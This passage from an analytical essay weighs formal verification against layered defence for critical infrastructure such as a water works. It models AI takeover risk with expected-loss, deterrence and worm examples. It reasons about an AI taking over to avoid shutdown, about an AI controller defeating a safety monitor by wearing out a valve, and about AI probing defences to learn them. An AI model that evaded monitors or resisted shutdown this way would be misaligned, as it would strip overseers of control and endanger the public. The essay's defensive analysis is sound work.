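If the proof existed, D would find it and open the valve, and the verifier would have certified an unsafe program. A sound verifier can't do that, so the proof doesn't exist. D searches forever and the valve stays shut, so D is safe, but this verifier can never certify it. A stronger verifier could certify D by assuming that the original one is sound, but there would be some other safe program that it couldn't certify.

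Another version uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A regular pattern has low complexity, while a random string usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that every sound verifier has a limit, and it can't prove that any string's complexity is above that limit.

To see why, suppose a program searches the verifier's proofs for one that some string has a complexity of at least L bits, then prints that string. The program needs a fixed number of bits, c, for the search, plus about log₂ L bits to store L. If c is 10,000 and L is 10,015, the total is 10,014 bits, so the program would print the string using fewer bits than the proven minimum. A sound verifier can't accept such a proof, so it can't certify a complexity of 10,015 bits or more for any string. Yet more than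 99.9% of 10,025-bit strings are at least that complex.

The theorem means that, for some safety rules, a given verifier can't certify every case that satisfies the rule. One such rule might require a very long encryption key to have no short description. Complicated systems can still be verifiable. A controller could be enormously complex because it contains a table of a billion random bits used only for encryption, but if the table can't affect the valve, a proof about the valve can still be short.

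These theorems rule out a single verifier that correctly certifies every safe system and rejects every unsafe one. They still allow a verifier that certifies many useful systems and rejects any it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. A utility would lose nothing by refusing to install D. The seL4 kernel is a complicated system that its designers built to be verified.

In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI (NIST, 2026). It presented the result as support for moving to a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. Continuous monitoring is sensible for an AI that accepts almost any request, since a fixed set of checks will probably miss some harmful ones. But a theorem of this kind doesn't show that a proof about a particular controller will fail.

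## How can proofs and layers be combined, and what should be hardened first?

Proofs and layers often complement each other, because each can stop some failures that the other misses. A false sensor reading can defeat a verified controller, but it can't disable an overflow drain. Proofs help when several barriers share software, since a single flaw could open them all at once unless engineers have proved that the software doesn't contain it.

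Layers can also make proofs cheaper. As astrangeattractor reads the limited data, the work of proving a program correct grows with the square of its length. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, a program of 100,000 lines would need

20 × (100,000 ÷ 10,000)² = 2,000 person-years.

If engineers can split the program into ten equal parts that interact only through narrow interfaces, each part needs 20 person-years, or 200 in total. If only one part can command the valve, they may need to verify only that one, but they must also show that the other nine can't interfere. AI has made all of these figures much smaller, but splitting a program still saves work if the work still grows in this way.

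### A verified kernel around unverified programs

An isolation kernel such as seL4 can provide that guarantee. In the divided gateway described earlier, suppose the managers' web page runs on Linux in one compartment and the program that sends commands to the plant runs in the other.

1. When the gateway starts, the kernel gives each compartment its own memory and a set of permissions, called capabilities, that the engineers have chosen. The Linux compartment may read the latest tank level. Only the command program may send messages to the controller.
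2. The processor blocks any attempt to reach memory outside a compartment, using tables that only the kernel can change.
3. A program that wants anything from outside its compartment has to ask the kernel and point to a capability. The kernel refuses if the program doesn't hold one.
4. Programs can pass capabilities on only through channels that the engineers have allowed, and can't give themselves more rights.

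This isolation makes it safer to assume that barriers fail separately, at least for programs on the same machine. It doesn't help if both compartments accept passwords from the same server.

The compartments all share a kernel and a processor, so a processor flaw like Spectre could expose every compartment at once. Most modern processors have several cores, which run programs at the same time, but the multi-core version of the seL4 kernel remains unverified, according to astrangeattractor. A manufacturer can either use a single core or give up the proof, and a utility might not notice which it has bought.

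Cloud companies use this kind of isolation on a much larger scale. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes how Amazon has formally verified key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' workloads separate on shared servers.

However, if many sites adopt the same verified kernel, they can all fail at once. Suppose the thousand water works in the earlier example, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, all switch to that kernel. If there is a 0.1% chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false, the expected number of failures falls from twenty to one. But that average comes from a 0.1% chance that all thousand fail together. Each utility is safer, but the country now faces a small risk of a nationwide failure instead of scattered local ones. Using several kinds of processor would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't help if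 the mistake were in the kernel's specification.

### A verified gateway

The kernel controls which program may send commands to the plant, but not whether the commands are sensible. A verified gateway can also restrict the commands themselves. At the water works, readings could leave through a data diode, while commands arrive by a separate route.

1. The gateway reads the incoming bytes and discards anything that isn't exactly in the format for setting a new target level.
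2. It checks that an engineer's security token has signed the command. It also checks a counter, so that an attacker can't record an old command and send it again.
3. It rejects any target outside the range from 1.5 to 3.3 m.
4. It throws the original message away and writes a new one containing only the approved number. An attacker therefore can't hide a second command inside the first, as was possible in Verdi.

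The engineers then prove that, whatever bytes arrive, the gateway sends the plant only new targets that are signed, recent and within range. Someone who steals a token can still choose a bad target, but can't order the tank to overflow.

This design also makes detection easier. Legitimate software never sends a badly formed command, so each rejection is a fairly reliable alarm. The gateway can record every failed attempt to get through it, but somebody has to act on the record.

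All remote commands now depend on one device and one set of keys. An attacker might flood the gateway with messages to shut the engineers out. The proof doesn't exclude this, because a gateway that blocks everything also satisfies the specification. The proof also doesn't cover a forgotten maintenance connection that bypasses the gateway.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a similar combination to protect AI models from the most capable states. It divides the data centre into strictly separated parts, connects some of them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for messages between them. RAND thinks companies could build such a centre now with proven technology, but accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many uses. Physical access would be hard to restrict at an unstaffed pumping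 station behind a fence.

A utility would probably want to build its gateway from existing software. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel with help from AI. These lines implement the handshake for WireGuard, a protocol that engineers can use to log in over an encrypted connection. Galois and Math, Inc., an AI company, aim to show that the code is memory safe and follows the protocol. RAND conceived and funded the project to test whether AI-assisted proof can handle deployed code at commercial speed.

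### A monitor that can take over

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a small verified monitor, which takes over if the system is about to leave a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup controller that works this way.

Suppose the utility installs an AI that fills the tank when electricity is cheap. The water rises by at most 0.2 m a minute and falls by at most 0.1 m, and the valve takes up to a minute to move. The tank overflows at 4 m, so the water must stay below that level, and the town needs at least 1 m in reserve for fires. A monitor between the AI and the valve reads the level once a minute.

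- Between 1.3 and 3.5 m, it passes on the AI's commands.
- At 3.5 m or above, it closes the valve. By the earlier proof, the water stays below 3.9 m.
- At 1.3 m or below, it opens the valve. The previous reading was above 1.3 m, so the level is still above 1.2 m when the monitor acts, and above 1.1 m when the valve has opened.

The lower limit also assumes that the open inlet delivers more water than the town uses. Neither limit depends on how the AI works, so the engineers can replace it with a newer model without changing the proof.

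The monitor makes it safer to assume that defenders can respond in time, because it acts within a minute or so and doesn't have to wait for staff to arrive.

If the AI and the monitor read the same sensor, an attacker who falsifies its readings defeats both, so the monitor should have its own sensor, preferably of a different type and wired directly to it. The specification may also be too narrow. An attacker who controls the AI could keep the water at a safe 2 m while opening and closing the valve every minute until it wears out. The engineers would need another rule limiting how often the AI can move the valve.

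In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour guarding AI components with simpler, conventionally engineered ones. They acknowledge that this is harder when the guard needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A float can detect when a tank is full, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, and may make the same mistakes as the AI it guards.

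Idaho National Laboratory, which developed cyber-informed engineering, is also interested in proofs. Its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes formal methods as a possible source of "guaranteed boundaries" on AI in critical infrastructure.

### Between ordinary code and full proof

Many programs will never get a full proof, but developers can still rule out some attacks. For new software, the easiest way is usually to use a memory-safe language such as Rust. The Rust compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, and adds a check wherever a program could read or write past the end of a list. If somebody wrote the copying routine in Rust and forgot the length check, a 65-byte message would stop the program instead of overwriting memory. The attacker could crash the program but couldn't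 use the bug to take over the machine. That is a large improvement, but a crashed controller may leave the valve open, so it also needs a safe way to fail.

Memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to astrangeattractor. That figure fits large C and C++ programs, but it probably overstates how much Rust would help a water works, where intruders often use stolen passwords or controllers that anyone can reach. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its rules in sections marked "unsafe", and nobody has verified its whole compiler.

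Developers can go further by proving the most important functions correct. With Verus, the tool that Amazon uses, they write preconditions and postconditions next to the Rust code, and a solver tries to prove that the code meets them. Google is developing a similar tool, Anneal, which uses Lean. Developers can also verify a design without verifying the code. Amazon's engineers found that verifying designs made them think more clearly and gave them the confidence to speed up code they would otherwise have left alone.

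| Measure | What it excludes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Most buffer overflows and uses of released memory | Crashes, faulty logic, stolen passwords | Rewriting old code |
| Proof that a program never crashes | Crashes and memory errors, for the inputs and calls covered | Wrong answers, other ways of calling the code | Computing, and a model of the machine |
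| Proof of a design | Mistakes in the design, if the model includes them | Mistakes in the code | Expert time |
| Proof that a component is correct | Any departure from its specification | A wrong specification, everything outside the component | Writing and checking the specification |

Many verified systems also share the same proof tools. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay advising philanthropists, describes how its author used an AI model to search five popular tools for bugs that would let them accept a false proof. The search found confirmed bugs in four, including Verus and Rocq, but none in ACL2. A supplier who verifies the kernel, the gateway and the monitor with the same tool therefore has less protection than three separate proofs seem to offer.

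### The data centres that run AI

If the AI that fills the tank runs in a rented data centre, an attacker there might alter its commands. A RAND study from June 2026, which consulted 23 experts, examined whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure that AI runs on, in the words of Society Speaks' discussion page about the study, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

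Later work shows that proofs are becoming feasible for some parts. AI models do most of their arithmetic in GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, unrelated to operating-system kernels. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that the researchers proved 83 of 149 such programs correct and found 38 bugs. They worked with PTX, a low-level language from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's software still has to translate PTX into the chip's instructions, so that translator remains in the trusted base.

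For security, the software that shares each processor among customers probably matters more than the arithmetic. A flaw there could let one customer read another's queries or stop the service for everyone. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a recently started project, funded by ARIA, to build this software with machine-checked proofs. Concurrency is a serious obstacle, because these systems do many things at once, and researchers lack good ways even to state some of the properties they want to prove.

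*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It suggests proving that AI agents can't leave approved systems and that limits on outgoing data always hold. It expects proof to secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components, but not to remove every risk. Even a perfectly isolated AI can give bad commands, so the water works would still need its own monitor.

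### Where the published priorities differ

The essay by astrangeattractor asks how much code people could verify with a very large but finite effort. It takes as its ceiling the 7,500 person-years that one estimate attributed to the Linux kernel in 2008. If AI makes the work s times faster, the largest program within reach has about

10,000 × √(7,500 × s ÷ 20) lines.

This gives about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The essay rounds these down to roughly 100,000, 500,000 and a million. It expected speed-ups of three to ten times over the following few years, so it recommended widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer investment. Its candidates included the database SQLite (156,000 lines) and libcurl, a library for transferring data over the internet (149,000 lines). It classed programs of around a million lines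 as high-risk investments.

Part of this advice is now out of date. Anthropic and Theorem's work suggests that the cost of proof has fallen much faster than the essay predicted, although their proofs mostly rule out crashes, while the essay's formula is based on a full proof of correctness. The essay's warning about adoption has held up better. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet traffic, but few people use it, partly because applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting.

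*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* puts more emphasis on a shortage of people. It advises philanthropists to train specialists around the world, build tools for a time when proofs are easy to produce, and send engineers to companies and cities that ask for help. It also recommends protecting closed products whose makers have little incentive to secure them, such as the software that utilities use to supervise their plants. A donor who followed only astrangeattractor's list of open-source libraries would miss these products.

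The essay opposes paying a few companies to rewrite popular software wholesale with AI. Much of what old software is supposed to do is recorded only in emails, bug reports and people's memories, so an AI could produce a verified replacement that lacks something users depend on. Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher mentioned in the essay, disagrees in a reply. He favours regenerating code regularly and expects recovering old specifications to become less of a problem. He argues that if nobody remembers why a nuclear plant's control software works as it does, AI should eventually redesign the whole plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely.

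Another commenter thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of writing specifications. It is very hard to specify everything Linux does, but easy to require that no program in a sandbox can write to a file outside it. This is the most useful reply for infrastructure, because a utility can state that no remote command may raise the target above 3.3 m without describing everything else its software does. Chlipala's proposal may be right in the long run, but a town needs to protect its water supply before anyone can redesign it.

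A January 2026 strategy from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, combines formal methods with zero-trust design, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. The two fit together well because a zero-trust network relies heavily on the programs that check requests, and those programs are good candidates for proof. This approach emphasizes how the parts connect more than which popular library to verify next.

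Many advocates of formal verification have a stake in it. Galois sells verification, Amazon sells the cloud services that its proofs protect, and Anthropic sells the models that write proofs. *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, by Alcides Fonseca, lists recent announcements from three verification companies, Harmonic, SF-Tensor and &Truth. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Byron Cook of Amazon and Kathleen Fisher of RAND, which funded Galois' WireGuard project, make the case for proof. The advice to philanthropists comes from someone who offers to run one of the projects it recommends, and Chlipala invites donors to contact him.

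Layered defence has at least as many vendors behind it as formal verification, including Dragos, Forescout, Cisco, Trend Micro and CrowdStrike. A commercial interest doesn't make a vendor's technical findings wrong, but its forecasts and cost comparisons deserve more caution. Admissions against a company's interest deserve more weight. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, for example, Mike Dodds of Galois points to the missing specifications that make verification hard to sell.

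### Old equipment and small utilities

Many utilities have controllers that they can't afford to replace and that nobody can verify, because the manufacturer has closed or never published how the device works. Layers are the only practical protection for these controllers. The utility can put a verified gateway in front of an old controller, so that only a few kinds of command reach it, and add a float valve that works whatever the controller does. The proof covers the gateway, so the utility doesn't have to change the controller.

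There are also too few specialists to work at every small utility. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If a team of four specialists spent two months at each, the work would take about 33,000 person-years, and the 2006 estimate was that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. Sending engineers to individual plants therefore can't be the main solution. Engineers could do far more good at the manufacturers, where verifying one gateway might protect thousands of towns.

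Critics of layered defence can reply that money spent on constant patching delays replacement. Suppose a utility spends $40,000 a year maintaining the firewalls, login servers and monitoring around an old controller. A new controller would cost $300,000 and need only $10,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in ten years, ignoring interest. But a utility that spends its whole budget on the old controller will never save enough to buy the new one.

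This is a good argument against some layers. It doesn't apply to a $5,000 float valve, which costs only two months of the expected saving and will still be useful after the replacement. It also doesn't justify buying just any new controller. If the new one runs a million lines of unverified code and connects to a cloud service, the utility may soon be paying $40,000 a year again.

A small utility should start by taking controllers off the public internet, closing unused connections and adding physical limits, none of which requires a specialist in formal verification. Governments and donors should pay for verified versions of components that many plants share, beginning with gateways and remote logins, because attackers can reach those first. When an old controller wears out, the utility can require its replacement to accept commands only through a verified gateway and to allow manual operation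 when the gateway is off.

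## How does each approach change the expected cost of an AI takeover?

The expected loss from a takeover is the product of three numbers:

chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm if it does.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, break risk down in nearly the same way, into attackers' willingness, their capability and the damage. (They work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next.)

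Layered defence can reduce the expected cost of an AI takeover in three ways. Barriers and alarms make an attack less likely to succeed, physical limits and manual operation reduce the harm, and a low chance of success may discourage the attacker from trying. Formal verification mainly removes particular attack paths, so its value depends on what other paths the attacker has.

### An illustrative example

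Suppose an attacker is certain to attack and can use software flaws, stolen credentials or compromised suppliers. These paths succeed with probability 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and a successful attack does 100 units of harm. (These numbers are invented.) The attacker takes the path most likely to succeed, so the expected loss is 1 × 0.30 × 100 = 30.

The engineers could verify the software, which would cut the probability of that path to 0.01. The probability doesn't reach zero because the trusted base may contain a flaw. They could also add layers that halve the probability of every path.

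| Defence | Software | Credentials | Suppliers | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 30 |
| Proof | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Layers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 15 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 5 |

The proof makes the software path 97% less likely to work, but reduces the expected loss by only two thirds, because the attacker switches to stolen credentials. Improving the proof further would not reduce the expected loss any more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a military example of the same problem. France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but didn't extend it along the border with Belgium, and Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of the gap.

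Substitution also changes the value of other measures. Suppose security tokens would cut the attacker's chance of success through the credentials path from 0.10 to 0.02. Without the proof, they don't reduce the expected loss, because the attacker uses the software path anyway. With the proof, they reduce the expected loss from 10 to 5, and suppliers become the best remaining path. A utility that assessed the tokens on their own would wrongly reject them.

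An attacker who can run many copies of an AI might try all three paths. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.40.

The expected loss is then 40 with no defence, 21 with layers, 15 with the proof and 8 with both. The losses are higher, but the ranking is the same.

The engineers may also have overlooked a path. Suppose the operators have already given an AI control of the plant, and it could misuse that access with a 0.20 chance of success. If neither the proof nor the layers cover this path, the expected loss is still 20 with both in place. Measures that halve the harm, such as manual operation and overflow drains, would reduce it to 10. These measures work against every path that leads to the same damage, including those nobody has thought of.

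### Detection and speed

Each probability in the example covers a whole campaign, which may include many tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, exposes the attacker with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of succeeding before exposure is then

s ÷ (s + c),

a formula that *Safety Cases* (2024) applies to AI systems that attempt a catastrophe. If s is 3% and c is 7%, the result is 0.30, as on the software path. Doubling the chance of exposure reduces it to about 0.18, exactly as much as halving the chance of success. Doing both reduces it to about 0.10.

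The formula treats the attempts as independent, but an AI that fails without being noticed may learn how the defences work. *Safety Cases* suggests allowing for this by giving the AI some failed practice attempts before measuring its chance of success. At the water works, testers could let an AI probe the gateway repeatedly before they start measuring how often it succeeds.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models attackers who learn. As in the earlier example of four barriers, they don't have to break a layer twice, but if an attempt exposes an attacker, the defenders repair every layer. In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers. A layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 layers is under 5%. Doubling the number of layers reduces that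 chance to about one in a hundred million.

As with the four barriers, a shared flaw would undo most of this benefit. A 0.1% chance that one flaw opens all 30 layers would make a breach about 100,000 times as likely, so a proof that rules out the flaw could reduce the risk more than many extra layers would.

Faster attacks could also make each layer less effective. In Lohn's model, if defenders detect intruders at a steady rate λ and a layer takes time τ to break, the attacker has a chance of e^(−λτ) of passing it unnoticed. If that chance is one half, an attacker about 6.6 times as fast would pass unnoticed 90% of the time, unless detection sped up as well.

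### Changing the assumptions

If the layers in the original example cut the expected loss from each path by only a tenth, they leave a total expected loss of 27. The proof by itself still leaves 10, because speed alone doesn't open a path that the proof has closed. The two together leave 9.

Proof has a different weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the environment model is wrong and the software path stays open. The expected loss with proof alone is

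0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14.

Adding layers that halve every path reduces this to 7.

| Defence | Original example | Weak layers | 20% chance of a wrong model | Both problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Proof | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Layers | 15 | 27 | 15 | 27 |
| Both | 5 | 9 | 7 | 12.6 |

The expected loss is 14 only if the attacker knows whether the software path is open. An attacker who knew only the odds would estimate its chance of success through that path at 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 0.07. It would choose stolen credentials instead, which give it a 0.10 chance, and the expected loss would stay at 10. Finding out whether the path is open takes probing, which may set off an alarm. But AI has made probing much easier, so defenders should probably plan for 14.

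Proof alone has a lower expected loss than the halving layers if the chance of a wrong model is below 25%, and a lower expected loss than the weak layers if that chance is below 85%. The combination has the lowest expected loss in every column, although the table leaves out the cost of each defence.

### When would an attacker not try?

An attacker who weighs the outcomes may decide not to attack. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which concerns coalitions of states, gives the expected payoff from an attack as

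(1 − R)B − RC,

where R is the chance of retaliation, B is the benefit if there is none, and C is the cost of suffering it. The same formula fits an attacker who gains B by succeeding and loses C by failing. If the chance of success is p, an attack is worthwhile only when

p > C ÷ (B + C).

For an attacker with B = 100 and C = 25, the threshold is 0.20. This attacker would try at the original 0.30, but either the proof (0.10) or the layers (0.15) would deter the attempt and reduce the expected loss to zero. If the attacker loses only 2 by failing, the threshold is about 0.02, and the attacker still tries when both defences are in place. Deterrence can make the same hardening far more valuable or add nothing, depending on how much the attacker has to lose.

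States have a lot to lose by attacking. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), the former US cyber commander Paul Nakasone says they know that America would respond, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Some criminals are cautious too. Halstead and Righetti describe Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million machines from 2008. Its creators never used the machines for a major attack because they feared prosecution.

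However, failure alone may not deter attackers much. Lohn lists several propositions about cyber conflict from Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, including the claim that defensive success doesn't discourage attackers. An intruder whose password is rejected loses almost nothing unless the attempt leads to exposure and some penalty. Deterrence also can't prevent accidents, and the experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

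For an AI acting for itself, the penalty might be shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that earns a reward at every step until humans shut it down. The AI can instead give up some reward once to take over, after which nobody can stop it. Suppose each step is worth 1, the AI values each later step 1% less than the one before, and humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 in total, and a future without shutdown is worth about 100. If the AI has to give up 10 to take over, it does better by taking over, with a total of about 90 instead of 50.

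That paper assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, a takeover is worthwhile only if

100p − 10 > 50,

so p must exceed 0.60. This AI wouldn't try even against the undefended system in the example. But if humans have a 10% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth only about 9 and the threshold falls to about 0.19. The AI would then attack the undefended system, but not one protected by the proof or the layers. An AI that expects people to replace it soon has less to lose, so hardening matters more. Nobody knows whether a real AI would weigh outcomes in this way.

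Hardening also raises the attacker's cost. If a campaign costs $1 million and the attacker can keep repeating it, the average cost of a success is about $3.3 million with no defence, $6.7 million with layers, $10 million with the proof and $20 million with both. The true cost of a campaign is very uncertain, as Lohn cites estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even against a far more capable AI, each layer would use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and make detection more likely.

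### When many systems must fall together

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that doing $100 billion of damage would require cutting power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The study found no single technical obstacle, and the main difficulty is coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A takeover would probably require at least as much coordination, since flooding one town wouldn't give anyone control of a country.

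A takeover is much less likely if it requires control of many systems and the attacks on them succeed or fail independently. Suppose it requires control of five systems, and an attack on each has a 30% chance of success. The probability that all five attacks succeed is 0.30⁵, or about 0.24%. Layers of defence that halve each attack's chance of success would reduce this probability by a factor of 32.

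Now suppose that all five use the same login software, and there is a 10% chance that the attacker finds a flaw in it that opens all of them. The total rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30⁵ ≈ 10.2%.

The table compares some ways to reduce the expected cost of an AI takeover. It assumes that a proof leaves a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw, perhaps because the specification is wrong.

| Defence | Chance that all five fall |
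|---|---:|
| None | 10.2% |
| Layers that halve each separate chance but don't stop the shared flaw | 10.0% |
| Proof of the shared software | 0.74% |
| Layers that also stop the shared flaw at each site half the time, independently | 0.32% |
| Proof and the better layers | 0.02% |

Extra passwords achieve almost nothing here if the flaw bypasses them. Verifying the shared software helps a lot, because one proof protects all five systems. But mediocre physical limits do even better if they fail independently, because the attacker has to get past all five. For example, float valves that work only half the time would protect any one town poorly, but many of them could seriously hinder a national attack.

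As with the verified kernel, replacing varied software with one verified product can make a simultaneous failure more likely. Suppose the five systems start with different login programs and no shared flaw, so the chance of losing all five is 0.24%. Switching to the verified program cuts the chance of losing any particular system from 30% to about 10.5%, but roughly doubles the chance of losing all five, to 0.5%. Programs that many systems already share are therefore the safest ones to verify.

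Worms can turn one flaw in shared software into many failures. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by America's National Security Agency. Within two months, two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, had used them to spread between Windows computers. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could have done around $100 billion. An accidental off switch in WannaCry stopped its attack after seven hours.

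NotPetya nearly wiped all the data of the shipping company Maersk. One important backup server in Ghana survived because a local blackout had knocked it offline shortly before the attack. That was luck, but a company can deliberately keep a copy offline.

A fault in a shared product can do similar damage without an attacker. Faulty rules from CrowdStrike started the global IT outage of 2024, and the World Economic Forum cites an estimate of $5 billion for the losses.

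Software diversity may protect less well in future. WannaCry could infect only certain versions of Windows, whereas a worm guided by an AI model could work out a different attack for each machine it reached. Failures might then be correlated even across systems that share no software, because the same capable attacker would be exploiting them all.

### How much defence is worth buying?

In what economists call a weakest-link model, the least protected part determines everyone's safety. Jack Hirshleifer's example is an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than the least careful neighbour. The three attack paths work the same way, so a utility should spend its next dollar on the path an attacker would choose.

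A takeover that requires compromising all five systems is the opposite case, because it fails if any one of them holds. Economists call this a best-shot problem. One very well-protected system might be enough, but each operator then has a reason to leave the expense to somebody else. Relying on one system would also be risky, because nobody knows which ones a takeover needs.

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled how much a single firm should spend on security. In their model, each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the previous dollar did, so the firm stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. For the two broad families of cases they analysed, the firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss.

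Suppose the water works expects to lose $1 million a year from attacks, and spending z million dollars a year divides the chance of a breach by 1 + 4z. The utility minimises

z + 1 ÷ (1 + 4z),

which gives z = 0.25. It spends $250,000 and halves the risk. If the town's losses bring the total to $25 million, the best spending is $2.25 million, which cuts the risk to a tenth. The utility has no financial reason to spend the extra $2 million, so a government that wants this protection has to require it or pay for it.

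This model suits layered defence better than formal verification, because a partial proof may not rule out any attacks. It also assumes that the loss is limited and that the firm cares only about its average loss. Neither assumption fits an AI takeover, because nobody could recover from one and try again.

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more. In one of their models, a program has N flaws and each side finds some at random. The attacker can use those that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is

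A × (N − D) ÷ N.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can use nine. The attacker can use 25 if each side finds 50, nine if each finds 90, and none if each finds them all. Investment by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar AI models.

The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find and that no new flaws appear. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November 2026, only about 12% had a known patch. If each side finds 90 flaws but the defender fixes only 12% of those it finds, the attacker can use about 80, compared with nine if the defender fixes them all. A proof avoids this delay in patching for the class of flaws it covers, because it can't succeed until engineers have removed them all.

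*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that defenders gain the later advantage only if they invest. That is a reasonable expectation for leading technology companies, but less so for a small utility. Halstead and Righetti think defenders might start to benefit 6 to 12 months after new AI tools appear, as software tested with those tools replaces older versions. A plant that keeps its controllers for decades would wait much longer.

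The defenders' advantage may also shrink. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which part of an attacker's AI works by eroding the defender's AI, so more defensive AI makes each extra unit of offensive AI more effective. This seems a bigger concern for software that learns to recognise intruders than for a mechanical device such as a float valve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

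### Comparing the bill with cybercrime

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is made up of about $200 billion in individuals' losses, $200 billion in businesses' losses and repairs, and $100 billion in other spending on defence.

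The business figure starts from a British government survey. In one year 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost an affected business £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses, this is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply by three to include other incidents, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world. The result is about $176 billion, which they round up. They acknowledge that the factor of three is a guess.

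The estimate of individuals' losses is just as sensitive to its assumptions. It scales up an American survey of six types of crime, assuming that these make up 30% of the total. Lukosiute and colleagues also report a share of 14% for 2024, which would raise the estimate from about $200 billion to roughly $440 billion.

Some kinds of hardening are cheap by comparison. Fitting a $5,000 float valve at each of America's 50,000 community water systems would cost $250 million. Theorem's projected $134 million for verifying most of the Nix software collection equals about 0.07% of one year's business losses. Even the pessimistic estimate of $17 billion, which assumes proof gets no cheaper, is under 9% of those losses. But proof would do little about ordinary fraud, and it would help only once businesses ran the verified software.

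The estimate of cybercrime's cost is also a poor guide to the benefits of protecting infrastructure. It leaves out deaths, lost production and lost access to public services, which would be among the main costs of a long blackout. It measures the cost of many small crimes rather than one enormous event like a takeover.

### Why takeover has no reliable price

Lukosiute and colleagues had 27 earlier estimates and large surveys, and their range still spans a factor of ten. They don't think the data are good enough to show an increase caused by AI directly, even after the increase has happened. There are no past cases of AI takeover to count.

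Expert judgement can partly fill such a gap, as in Halstead and Righetti's report on worms. They asked a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the most powerful kind of exploit. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. They had all read an earlier version of the report, which may explain some of the agreement.

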